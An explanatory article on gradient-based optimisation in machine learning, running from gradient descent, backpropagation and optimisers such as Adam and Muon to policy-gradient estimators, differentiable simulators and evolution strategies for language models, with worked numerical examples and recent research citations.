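# Gradient-based optimisation in machine learning: losses, rewards and economic objectives

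## What does it mean to train a model by optimising an objective?

Machine learning is a way to build computer programs whose behaviour comes from data instead of rules written by a programmer. The program, called a model, is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. The straight line y = wx is a model with one parameter, the slope w. A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, is a far longer formula that turns text into probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one). The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, describes a language model with a trillion parameters.

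Training a model means searching for good parameter values. Someone must first define what counts as good, nearly always as a single number that depends on the parameters, called the objective function. When lower is better, the objective is usually called a loss, and it typically measures how far the model's outputs are from given answers. When higher is better, the objective is often an average reward, where a reward is a score given to an output or action after the model produces it. Profit and auction revenue can also serve as objectives.

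The gradient steers the search. It is the list of slopes of the objective with respect to each parameter, and each slope is the rate at which the objective changes when that parameter moves and the rest stay put. Gradient descent moves all the parameters a short way against their slopes, recomputes the slopes, and repeats. Gradient ascent moves along them. With θ for the parameters, f for the objective, ∇f for its gradient and η for the step size (practitioners also say "learning rate"), the updates are

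descent: θ ← θ − η ∇f(θ)

ascent: θ ← θ + η ∇f(θ)

Minimising f and maximising −f are the same calculation. The slopes of −f are the slopes of f with their signs reversed, so an ascent step on −f adds η × (−∇f), just as a descent step on f does. Training software usually minimises, so people who want to maximise a reward give it the negative of that reward. If maximising a reward is harder than minimising a loss, the difficulty must come from something other than the sign.

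### One parameter, worked by hand

Take two data points, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the model y = wx. For the loss, use the average of half the squared error:

f(w) = ½ [½(w − 2)² + ½(2w − 4)²] = (5/4)(w − 2)²

Its slope is

f′(w) = ½ [(w − 2) × 1 + (2w − 4) × 2] = (5w − 10)/2

The value w = 2 fits both points perfectly. Gradient descent approaches it using only the slope of the loss at the current w. At the starting value w = 0, the loss is 5 and the slope is −5, so the loss falls as w rises. With a step size of 0.1, w moves to 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The slope there is −3.75, so the next value is 0.875, and the one after that is about 1.156. Over the first two steps, the loss falls from 5 to 2.81 to 1.58.

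With step size η, each update multiplies the distance from w to 2 by 1 − 2.5η. At η = 0.1 that factor is 0.75, so each update removes a quarter of the remaining error.

| Step size | Factor | w after 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0, 0.5, 0.875, 1.156 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0, 2, 2, 2 |
| 0.8 | −1 | 0, 4, 0, 4 |
| 1.0 | −1.5 | 0, 5, −2.5, 8.75 |

Above 0.8 the factor is larger than one in size, so w overshoots by more on each step and the loss grows without limit. This happens because the slope describes the curve only near the current w. With a step size of 0.1, the slope alone would give a drop in loss of 0.1 × 5² = 2.5 on the first step. The actual drop is 2.19, because the curve flattens as w moves, and the gap widens with longer steps. Nobody can calculate the safe limit as above for a real model, so engineers find step sizes by trial and vary them during the run. *Nemotron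 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a language model with 120 billion parameters, describes raising the step size over the first 200 billion tokens of text, holding it steady, and then cutting it to a hundredth of its peak over the last 5 trillion.

The method goes back to a note that the French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy published on 18 October 1847. Lemaréchal (2012), in *Cauchy and the Gradient Method*, explains that Cauchy wanted to compute the orbits of heavenly bodies by solving a system of equations in six unknowns. He squared the quantities that ought to be zero, added them up, and reduced the total by moving each unknown against its slope. The note gives several ways to choose the step size. One is to use whichever step lowers the function most along the chosen line. In the two-point example, that step is 0.4, and it reaches the answer in one update. Another, meant for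 use close to a solution, is to divide the function's current value by the sum of the squared slopes. In the example, this gives 5/25 = 0.2 and halves the error with each update.

Cauchy was much less rigorous about whether the procedure always reaches a solution. Lemaréchal points out that a sum of squares can have a local minimum above zero, a low point where the steps stop without reaching a solution. Cauchy promised to return to the subject in a later paper, but that paper does not seem to exist. This gap matters for neural networks, the layered formulas behind most modern machine learning, because their losses are not simple bowls like the one above. In general, nobody can guarantee that gradient descent will find the lowest loss such a network could reach. People use it because the losses it reaches have proved low enough to be useful.

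### How to get a trillion slopes at once

One way to measure a slope is to nudge a parameter, run the model again and see how the loss changes. With a trillion parameters, that would take a trillion runs for a single update. Backpropagation computes every slope with one forward pass and one backward pass through the model.

Backpropagation works because a neural network is a chain of simple operations, and the chain rule of calculus gives the slope of the whole chain as the product of the slopes of its operations. For example, a tiny network might have two layers, h = ax and y = bh, with loss ½(y − t)² for a target t. If x = 1, t = 2, a = 0.5 and b = 2, running the network forwards gives h = 0.5, y = 1 and a loss of 0.5. Going backwards, the slope of the loss with respect to y is y − t = −1. Since y = bh, the slope with respect to b is −1 × h = −0.5, and with respect to h it is −1 × b = −2.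 Since h = ax, the slope with respect to a is −2 × x = −2.

The slope for h was a by-product, but the loss depends on everything earlier in the chain only through h, so this slope is the only result from later in the chain needed to compute the earlier slopes. In a deep network this reuse happens at every layer. The backward run takes only a small multiple of the forward run's computation, however many parameters there are, but the computer has to keep intermediate values such as h in memory until the backward run reaches them. One descent step of size 0.1 takes a to 0.7 and b to 2.05, and the loss drops from 0.5 to 0.16. Any pair with ab = 2 would bring the loss to zero, and which of these solutions training reaches depends on the starting point and the update rule. A 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation the standard method for neural networks,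 though others had worked out the backward calculation earlier.

### Noisy gradients, momentum and Adam

An exact gradient averages over all the data. For a language model that means trillions of tokens, too many to process before each update, so training uses a stochastic gradient, which is the gradient on a random sample, or mini-batch. In the two-point example, the slopes at w = 0 are −2 for the first point and −8 for the second. A point picked at random gives the true slope, −5, on average, but each pick is noisy. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard result that the variance of this noise shrinks in proportion to the size of the batch, so a batch four times as large halves the typical error. Batches have become very large, and *Nemotron 3 Super* used about 25 million tokens in each, or roughly a million updates over 25 trillion tokens.

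When gradients are noisy, the step size has to shrink for training to settle. If the second data point moves to (2, 5), the best slope becomes w = 2.4, where the gradients for the two points are 0.4 and −0.4. A method that uses one point at a time never settles there if its step size stays constant. Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro worked out in 1951 that the step sizes should have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do. The infinite sum lets the parameters travel as far as they need to, and the finite sum of squares keeps the accumulated noise under control. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) observes that these conditions strictly concern training that never ends. Real runs stop, and three large models in the paper's comparison finished with the step size at a tenth of its peak.

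Momentum averages out some of the noise by basing each update on a running average of recent gradients, m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g, where g is the newest gradient and β₁ is commonly 0.9. Gradient components that keep changing sign from batch to batch largely cancel in this average, while consistent ones remain. Momentum also helps when the loss is shaped like a long, narrow valley, where plain gradient descent wastes steps zigzagging between the walls.

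Adam, introduced in 2014, also keeps a running average of the squared gradient: v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g². It then moves each parameter by η × m/(√v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v gives each parameter its own step length. A parameter with steady slopes near 100 and another with steady slopes near 0.01 both move by about η per update, whereas plain gradient descent would move the first ten thousand times as far. If a parameter's slopes are mostly noise, m is small compared with √v and the parameter hardly moves.

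Language model developers mostly use a variant, AdamW, which also shrinks every weight slightly at each update, a technique called weight decay. In plain gradient descent, this has the same effect as adding a penalty on large weights to the loss. In AdamW it doesn't, because the shrinkage bypasses the division by √v. With either method, training no longer heads exactly toward the minimum of the stated loss. Apte proves this for a simple quadratic. For the two-point example with a decay of 0.1, the formula gives a resting point of w = 1.92, while the best fit is 2. Apte's remedy is to fade out the decay as the step size falls. On a model of about 930 million parameters, this reached the same loss in roughly 30% fewer steps, but the result may not carry over to models a thousand times larger.

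### What large models actually use

Adam treats the parameters as one long list, but most of a language model's parameters sit in matrices. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses that structure. A matrix can stretch space by different amounts in different directions. Muon replaces the matrix of momentum values with the closest matrix that stretches every direction equally, which prevents a few directions from dominating the update. If the momentum is factored as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the stretch factors, the replacement is UVᵀ. Exact factoring would be slow, so implementations approximate UVᵀ with several rounds of matrix multiplication.

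By 2026, developers were split between Muon and AdamW. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 with a version of Muon on 15.5 trillion tokens and reported no sudden jumps in the loss. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using Muon for most of the model and AdamW for a few parts, including the layers that take tokens in and predict them at the end. According to PyTorch, the project behind a widely used machine learning library, Zhipu AI also used Muon for GLM-4.5 and GLM-5. NVIDIA trained *Nemotron 3 Super* with AdamW, and presumably used it for the model's larger successor too, since *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the same recipe with a few adjustments. Nemotron 3 Super is a counterexample to Apte's claim that Muon is the main optimiser of every recent open frontier "mixture-of-experts" model (one that runs only part of its parameters on each token) whose developers have disclosed the recipe. *The Ephemeral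 Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues, 2026) still calls AdamW the de facto choice for most large language models.

Whether Muon is better than AdamW depends on whether the trainer is short of data or computing time. Khona and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, trained models of up to 72 billion parameters and found that Muon and a related method, SOAP, consistently beat AdamW, whose results got worse at very large batch sizes. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that the speed-up from matrix methods like these shrank from 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) compared Muon and AdamW on very small models. Given the same data, Muon ended with the lower test loss in all 20 paired runs. Given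 the same computing time, AdamW came out 3 to 7% ahead on language, because Muon's own arithmetic took up more than half of the training time. That last figure comes from an unoptimised implementation on a single chip, so it isn't a reliable guide to large clusters. Muon's advantage per token looks solid, but its advantage per hour depends largely on how efficiently it is implemented.

Evidence is mixed on whether developers must keep the original optimiser when they train a finished model further on narrower data. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports that switching does damage. Zhao and colleagues tried 49 combinations of AdamW and Muon across the two stages on models of 1.2 billion parameters, tuning the step size for each. They found little sign of a penalty in the final benchmark scores, though switching made the models forget somewhat more of their original training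 data.

### Where the loss for language models comes from

Squared error suits models that predict quantities. A language model predicts a probability for each possible next token, and is usually trained with cross-entropy loss. This loss follows from maximum likelihood, the statistical principle of choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable.

Suppose the model gives the correct token probability 0.5 in one case, 0.25 in a second and 0.8 in a third. The probability it gives to all three together is the product, 0.1. With billions of cases such a product becomes too small for a computer to store, so take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum and leaves the best parameters where they were, since a larger number always has a larger logarithm. Flip the sign to get something to minimise and divide by the number of cases N:

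L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the model with parameters θ gives to the answer yᵢ when the input is xᵢ. This is the cross-entropy loss, which is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22)/3, or about 0.77, in the small example. Maximum likelihood also leads to squared error if we assume that the answers scatter around the model's prediction in a bell curve of fixed width. Under that assumption, the two-point example was a maximum likelihood problem.

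Cross-entropy loss is lowest on average when a model's predicted probabilities match the true ones. Suppose a token follows a certain phrase 70% of the time. A model that gives it a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.61. A model that gives it 50% averages 0.69, and an overconfident one that gives it 99% averages 1.39, because its loss is very large in the 30% of cases where the token doesn't appear. The 0.61 is the entropy of the data, the uncertainty that no model can remove. Any average loss above that is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true probabilities and the model's, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two agree.

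A language model computes a score for every possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient of the loss with respect to a token's score is the probability the model gave that token, minus one if that token actually came next. Each descent step raises the score of the correct token and lowers the scores of the others in proportion to the probabilities the model gave them.

### Why nobody trains on accuracy

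Gradient ascent cannot maximise accuracy directly, even when accuracy is what we care about, as it is when sorting email into spam and not spam. Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.30, and a small change in the parameters raises it to 0.31. The model still picks the wrong label, so accuracy does not change. Accuracy changes only when the probability crosses one half, and there it jumps. As a function of the parameters, it looks like a staircase, with a slope that is zero on the steps and undefined at the jumps. On a step, the update is η times zero, so the parameters do not change. Cross-entropy falls from 1.20 to 1.17 for the same small improvement, so it has a nonzero gradient that the optimiser can follow.

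People train classifiers on cross-entropy and report accuracy. Cross-entropy is a surrogate, an objective used in place of the one we want because it is easier to optimise. Loss and accuracy usually improve together, but this isn't guaranteed. Suppose one model gives the correct label a probability of 0.51 on each of three emails, and another gives it 0.99, 0.99 and 0.40. The first model gets all three right and has an average loss of 0.67. The second gets one wrong but has an average loss of 0.31, so a trainer who looked only at the loss would pick the less accurate model.

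### What makes this case easy

Everything so far belongs to supervised learning, which is training on examples that come with answers. Three conditions make it straightforward.

The loss is differentiable, which means that a small change in the parameters produces a small, computable change in the loss. Backpropagation can trace this change through every operation between the two. Squared error and cross-entropy are differentiable in this sense, but accuracy is not.

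Because each training example includes the correct token, the gradient of cross-entropy raises that token's score even if the model gave it a probability of one in a million. The model does not have to produce the token by chance first.

The data do not depend on the model. The emails in the training set are the same emails whatever the parameters are, which is why the average slope over a random batch is, apart from noise, the slope of the whole objective. If the parameters also influenced which cases turn up, the average loss would be Σ p_θ(z) ℓ(θ, z), where p_θ(z) is the probability of case z and ℓ(θ, z) is the loss on it, and the product rule would give its gradient two parts:

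Σ p_θ(z) ∇ℓ(θ, z) + Σ ℓ(θ, z) ∇p_θ(z)

Supervised learning needs only the first sum, since there the probabilities of the cases do not move and the second sum is zero.

When a person scores a chatbot's reply from one to ten, no formula connects the score to the chatbot's parameters, so the score can't be differentiated with respect to them. The score also doesn't come with a correct reply to compare against, and the person scores only replies the chatbot happened to write.

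## How can a reward be maximised when it cannot be differentiated?

Like a person's score for a chatbot's reply, the result of a software test or a game cannot be differentiated with respect to the model's parameters. The parameters do, however, set the probability of each thing the model might do. A model seen in this way, as a rule that gives every possible action a probability, is a policy. Training can raise the policy's average reward:

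J(θ) = Σ p_θ(a) r(a)

Here p_θ(a) is the probability of action a, r(a) is its reward, and the sum runs over all possible actions. The rewards are fixed numbers, but the probabilities change smoothly with θ, so J has a gradient even though r has none:

∇J(θ) = Σ r(a) ∇p_θ(a)

This is the kind of sum that vanishes in supervised learning. Here it is the whole gradient.

### Learning from the model's own choices

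Nobody can add up this sum for a language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible answers of 20 tokens. If the sum were an average over the model's own choices, a few samples would be enough to estimate it, but an average needs a factor of p and the sum has ∇p instead. The rule for the slope of a logarithm supplies the missing factor. Since ∇log p = ∇p/p, we can replace ∇p with p ∇log p:

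∇J(θ) = Σ p_θ(a) r(a) ∇log p_θ(a)

The gradient of the expected reward is the average of r(a) ∇log p_θ(a) over actions sampled from the model. A training algorithm can estimate it by letting the model act, collecting the reward, and multiplying that reward by the gradient of the log-probability of the action taken, which backpropagation computes. The reward is only a multiplier, so it can come from a test suite, a referee or a person.

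This is the score-function estimator. Statisticians call ∇log p the score, which is unrelated to the reward. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) traces the estimator to several groups working separately in the 1960s, one of them on the design of stable nuclear reactors. In machine learning it is better known as REINFORCE, the name Ronald Williams gave to his 1992 algorithm.

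Suppose a policy chooses between action A, which gives a reward of 1, and action B, which gives a reward of 0. The policy has one parameter, θ, and chooses A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). This is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. At θ = −1.386, p is 0.2. The average reward equals p, and the slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), so the true gradient of the average reward is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

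A learner that doesn't know the rewards has to estimate the gradient from samples. Each estimate is the reward times the slope of the chosen action's log-probability, which is 1 − p = 0.8 for A and −p = −0.2 for B. The policy picks A one time in five, which gives an estimate of 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. Otherwise it picks B, and the estimate is 0. The estimates average 0.16, the true gradient, but no single estimate is close to that. Their variance is 0.2 × 0.8² − 0.16² = 0.1024, so the standard deviation is 0.32, twice the size of the gradient.

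### Baselines

Subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the average estimate unchanged, because the average of ∇log p is always zero:

Σ p ∇log p = Σ ∇p = ∇ Σ p = ∇1 = 0

A constant subtracted from the reward is called a baseline, and the difference is called the advantage. The baseline doesn't change the average gradient estimate, but it has a large effect on how noisy the estimate is.

| Rewards for A and B | Baseline | Estimate after A | Estimate after B | Average | Variance |
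|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | none | 0.8 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.1024 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.0576 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 101 and 100 | none | 80.8 | −20 | 0.16 | 1,625.7 |

A baseline of 0.2, the policy's average reward, cuts the variance by nearly half. Reducing the typical error to a tenth of the gradient takes 400 samples without the baseline and 225 with it. Baselines are standard because, without one, adding 100 to both rewards multiplies the variance by almost 16,000 (last row), even though it doesn't change which action is better. When all rewards are positive, every sample raises the probability of the action taken, and the better action gains only because its increases are slightly larger.

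The best baseline is an average that weights each reward by the square of its slope, rather than the plain average reward (Kämmerer, 2019, *On Policy Gradients*). In the example this baseline is 0.8, and every sample then gives a gradient estimate of exactly 0.16. Such exact estimates occur only in problems with two actions and fixed rewards, and computing the baseline requires knowing what the learner is trying to find out. In practice people often use a running average of past rewards, but Mohamed and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee a lower variance than having no baseline.

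No baseline solves the problem of rare success. If the probability of A were one in a million, the policy would need about a million tries to get its first reward, and until then it would have nothing to learn from. Cross-entropy training avoids this because each example supplies the correct answer.

### Long sequences and delayed rewards

A game of chess is a sequence of actions, each taken in some state, with the opponent's replies in between. The probability of a whole game is a product. It contains the policy's probability for each of its own moves, π_θ(a_t | s_t), and the probability of each reply from the opponent. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the terms for the opponent drop out of the gradient because they don't contain θ:

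∇J(θ) = average of R × Σ_t ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

R is the total reward for the game. The learner only needs to be able to play, and doesn't need a formula for the opponent. The same holds for a language model, where each action is a token and the state is the text so far.

The drawback of this generality is that every action is graded by the same total reward. If the policy wins after 40 moves, the formula rewards all 40, including a blunder on move 12 that the opponent failed to punish. The blunder will turn up more often in losses, so the average will come out right over enough games, but that can take a great many. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) notes that the sum of slopes has one roughly uncorrelated term per step, so the variance of the estimate grows almost in proportion to the length of the sequence.

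The learner can reduce noise in the gradient estimate, without changing its average, by weighting each action by only the rewards that followed it. This works because an action cannot affect rewards that arrived before it. If three moves earn 1, 0 and 5, their weights become 6, 5 and 5 instead of 6, 6 and 6.

A second remedy is to discount, multiplying a reward that comes k steps later by γᵏ, with γ slightly below 1. With γ = 0.9, the three weights become 5.05, 4.5 and 5. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives REINFORCE with discounting. Discounting makes the estimate less noisy because distant, mostly unrelated rewards count for less. It also biases the estimate when actions have lasting effects, since at γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value.

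The baseline can also depend on the state. A second model, called a critic, learns to predict the reward still to come from each state, and the learner subtracts that prediction. The learner can also weight each move by how much it changes the prediction. Suppose the critic gives the policy a 95% chance of winning before the blunder on move 12 and 40% after it. The blunder's weight is then 0.40 − 0.95 = −0.55, even if the policy goes on to win. Weighting moves this way lets the critic's errors bias the gradient. Some methods for training language models to reason use no critic and give every token in an answer the same weight.

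The estimator works with almost any reward, but it needs probabilities that change smoothly with the parameters and a set of possible actions that does not depend on them. Mohamed and colleagues give an example where it fails, in which x is drawn uniformly between 0 and θ and the reward is x. The average reward is θ/2, so the gradient is ½. The density of each possible x is 1/θ, and the derivative of its log with respect to θ is −1/θ, so the estimator averages −½, which has the wrong sign. It leaves out the larger values of x that become possible when θ rises, because no sample drawn at the old θ can include them.

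### Differentiating through the outcome

The score-function estimator uses only the reward's values, not its slope. If the reward is a known, smooth function of a continuous outcome, pathwise gradients can use its slope, which indicates how to change the outcome to increase the reward.

The reparameterisation trick separates the randomness from the parameters. We draw ε from a standard bell curve and compute x = μ + σε, instead of drawing x directly from a bell curve with mean μ and width σ. The distribution of x is the same, but x is now a differentiable function of μ and σ, and ε doesn't depend on either. For any smooth f, the slope of f(x) with respect to μ is f′(x), and averaging it over many draws of ε estimates the gradient of the expected value of f(x).

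For example, take f(x) = x² with μ = σ = 1. The average of f is μ² + σ², so the true slope with respect to μ is 2. The pathwise estimate from one draw is 2x, with variance 4. The score-function estimate is x²(x − μ)/σ², which also averages 2 but has variance 30, and the best constant baseline only reduces that to 14.

Mohamed and colleagues compared the estimators on several families of functions and found no universal ranking. The variance of the pathwise estimate depends on the function's slopes, so it grows as the function gets more jagged. With f(x) = cos(5x) in place of x², the pathwise variance is about 12.5, while the score-function variance is about 0.5 because the cosine stays between −1 and 1. Pathwise gradients also require every step from the parameters to the reward to be differentiable. Picking a token in a language model is not a differentiable step, because a token cannot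 be changed by a small amount.

### Simulators with gradients

Pathwise gradients suit robotics because it involves long chains of continuous steps. An ordinary physics simulator takes a state and an action and returns the next state. A differentiable simulator also returns the derivatives of the next state with respect to the current state and action, as *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) explains, so backpropagation can run through a whole simulated movement. *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (2026) lists Brax, MuJoCo, DiffTaichi and NVIDIA's Warp as current examples.

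Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) showed in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* that whether exact slopes are better than slopes estimated from noisy trials depends on the physics. They identified several ways the pathwise gradient, which uses exact slopes, can go wrong.

The simplest case where the pathwise gradient fails is a reward that jumps. Suppose the reward is 1 if θ + w is at least zero and 0 otherwise, where w is standard normal noise. At θ = 0, the average reward rises with a slope of 0.40. But the reward in any single trial is flat on both sides of the jump, so the pathwise gradient is zero every time, and more samples don't help. Its variance is also zero, which makes the estimate look reliable. The score-function estimate has the correct mean of 0.40, with a variance of 0.34 per sample. Such jumps are common in physical tasks, for example when a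 small change decides whether a ball clears a wall or hits it.

Simulators often replace a jump with a steep ramp, which makes the pathwise gradient correct on average but usually wrong in practice. If the ramp is 0.001 wide, its slope is 1,000, and about one trial in 2,500 lands on it. A batch of 100 trials misses the ramp 96% of the time and gives a gradient estimate of zero. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias, and it arises in standard models of friction, where a narrower ramp makes the simulation more realistic but the gradient estimate worse.

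Stiff contact causes problems even without a jump. Many simulators treat a collision as a stiff spring, which makes the slopes very large. When Suh and colleagues optimised a 200-step pushing task, pathwise gradients did better with a soft spring (stiffness 10) and score-function gradients did better with a stiff one (stiffness 1,000).

In chaotic systems, the slopes of successive steps multiply. If each step amplifies a small change by 10%, 200 steps amplify it about 190 million times. On a double pendulum, a standard example of chaos, the variance of the pathwise gradient overtook that of the score-function gradient as the simulation got longer. The score-function gradient's variance also grows with the length of the simulation, but it depends on the size of the rewards, not their slopes.

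These faults affect the final result of training as well as its speed. In one of Suh and colleagues' tasks, a thrown ball has to make a pivoting bar spin as fast as possible. Optimisation with pathwise gradients kept improving the hit until the ball missed the bar, and it never recovered. Optimisation with score-function gradients settled on a safer throw. In a tennis-like task with 21 parameters, the policy trained with pathwise gradients still missed many balls, while the one trained with score-function gradients returned them.

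A weighted average can combine the pathwise and score-function estimates. Giving more weight to the estimate that varies less fails at a jump, where the pathwise estimate has zero variance and would get all the weight. Suh and colleagues therefore cap the pathwise weight when the two estimates disagree by more than a set tolerance. The mixture matched the better estimator on the pushing task and learned slightly faster than score-function gradients on the tennis task. The tasks were small, though, and the cap relies on a score-function estimate accurate enough to reveal the disagreement.

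### Perturbing the parameters instead of the actions

Evolution strategies need no derivatives. They make many copies of the model, add different random noise to each copy's parameters, score each copy, and move the original parameters towards those of the copies that scored well.

This is the score-function estimator again, with a whole set of parameters playing the role of the action. If the copies come from a bell curve of width σ centred on θ, each copy is θ + σε, and the slope of its log-probability with respect to θ is ε/σ. With F for the reward that a copy earns, the formula becomes

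gradient = average of F(θ + σε) × ε/σ

This is the gradient of a blurred objective, the average reward in a neighbourhood of θ. Blurring gives a slope to an objective that changes only in steps. Suppose a model picks action A, which earns a reward of 1, when θ is at least 0, and otherwise picks B, which earns nothing. At θ = −0.5, small changes in θ leave the model picking B, so the original objective is flat there. With σ = 1, about 31% of the copies land above zero and earn the reward, and the gradient estimate averages 0.35, so θ rises. With σ = 0.1, only about one copy in 3.5 million would earn the reward. A large σ makes distant improvements detectable but also blurs away detail.

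Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used this method to train policies for simulated robots and Atari video games. Each computer sent the others only one number per trial, the score, because they could all recreate the noise from shared random seeds. With 1,440 processors, they trained a simulated humanoid to walk in under ten minutes. On most Atari games, the method matched A3C, a standard reinforcement learning method of the time. It used 3 to 10 times as much data but about a third of the computation per unit of data, because it did not use backpropagation.

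The noise is added once per trial, so the variance from exploration doesn't grow with the number of steps as it does when the policy samples every action. Kämmerer notes the drawback that the method ignores when in the trial a reward arrived.

| | Score function | Pathwise | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must be differentiable | The log-probability of each action | Everything from parameters to reward | Nothing |
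| Main source of bias | Parameters that change which actions are possible | Jumps in the outcome | Blurring of the objective |
| What raises the variance | Long sequences, rewards far from the baseline | Steep or chaotic dynamics | A large number of parameters |
| Work per trial | One run, plus a backward pass through the policy | One run, plus a backward pass through policy and simulator | One run |

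Evolution strategies may need many perturbations to estimate the gradient of a model with many parameters. If the reward is a linear function of D parameters, an estimate from N perturbations points in nearly the same direction as the true gradient only when N is comparable to D. When N is much smaller than D, the cosine of the angle between them is about √(N/D), where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For 30 perturbed copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the cosine is about 0.00014. Salimans and colleagues argued that the difficulty depends on how many directions affect the reward, not on the raw number of parameters. For example, feeding a model every input twice doubles its parameters without making the problem harder.

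### Evolution strategies on language models

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) put this argument to a severe test. It applied evolution strategies to all the parameters of language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using just 30 copies of the model per update. Earlier work had used 10,000 or more copies of far smaller models. The task was Countdown, which asks for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number, such as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 for 950. Averaged over seven models, accuracy rose by 36.4 percentage points with evolution strategies, compared with 17.9 with PPO and about 21 with GRPO, two reinforcement learning methods based on the score-function estimator.

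The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, solved 0.1% of the problems before training. After training with PPO or GRPO it solved at most 0.5%, as one would expect when there are almost no correct answers to reinforce, but evolution strategies raised this to 14.4%. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some perturbed copies may be better models than the original, which gives the search improvements to build on that sampling more answers from the original would not.

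Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), a group at Berkeley, could not reproduce the advantage of evolution strategies over GRPO. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, they ran Qiu and colleagues' code against a different implementation of GRPO on four tasks and two small models. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by 3 or 4 points. The two studies' results differ mostly in how well GRPO did. On Countdown with Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO reached about 14% in the first study and 56.4% in the second, while evolution strategies reached 37.3% and 53.0%. Abdi and colleagues list the implementation, the settings and the evaluation as possible reasons. The large margin in the first study is therefore weak evidence that evolution strategies are better, though both studies show that they work.

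Abdi and colleagues also found that accuracy on HellaSwag fell by about 10% from its best level as evolution strategies trained the model on Countdown, but stayed stable under GRPO. HellaSwag is a test of common sense unrelated to Countdown. After 500 updates, evolution strategies had moved the parameters about a thousand times as far as GRPO had, and Abdi and colleagues attribute the forgetting to this drift.

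*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) disputes that explanation. Ba, Zheng and colleagues found that the gains came from a small subset of the larger parameter changes, and that most of the rest contributed little. This fits the cosine calculation above, where nearly all of each update is random movement at right angles to the gradient. With suitable settings, their models kept most of their other abilities despite the drift, so they attribute the earlier result to overfitting on a small training set. This is possible, since Abdi and colleagues trained on only 200 examples per task and tracked forgetting with a single test.

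Ba and colleagues also gave both methods the same amount of computation, with 32 perturbed copies for evolution strategies and 8 sampled answers per question for GRPO. They measured how often a model's first answer was right, and how often at least one of 16 or 32 answers was. GRPO improved first answers more, but evolution strategies did better with 16 or 32 tries. In the easier of two training setups, GRPO made both multiple-try scores worse than before training in 15 of 18 comparisons. GRPO tends to concentrate probability on answers the model already favours, so right answers that it gives only occasionally become rarer. Running one method after the other combined some of the benefits of each.

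They also found that larger models need fewer copies per update, although one might expect more parameters to require more copies. Qiu and colleagues guess that only a few directions matter when adjusting a model that has already learned a great deal, but they did not test this. The largest model in any of the three studies had 8 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Kimi K2.

Some researchers use evolution strategies because their reward is awkward to fit into ordinary training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses them to train a model, rewarding agreement between its answer to a question and its separate answer about whether it knows the answer. The paper argues that backpropagation cannot compute a gradient across two separate inputs. Backpropagation indeed cannot differentiate this reward, but the score-function estimator could still weight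 the log-probabilities of both answers by the shared reward, so evolution strategies are convenient here rather than necessary.

Others perturb parameters even when the loss is differentiable, because backpropagation must store many intermediate values in memory. *GRZO* (2026) describes a method of this type that needs only two forward passes per update. It averaged 78.6 on nine language tasks with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, compared with 75.6 for MeZO, an earlier method that also uses two.

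## Is maximising a reward the same as minimising a loss with the sign changed?

Flipping the sign turns a reward into a loss, but the resemblance goes further than that, because learning from rewards and learning from given answers can share one line of code. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial chapter on policy optimisation, prints that line. In symbols it is

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ wᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Each yᵢ is an answer to the input xᵢ, and wᵢ is its weight. If the model produced the answers and the weights are their rewards, a descent step on L is an ascent step along the score-function estimate, also known as the policy gradient. If the answers come from a dataset and every weight is 1, L is the cross-entropy loss. Supervised fine-tuning, or training an existing language model further on given answers, is therefore a special case of the policy gradient. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie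 and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the case with a fixed dataset and an advantage that always equals 1.

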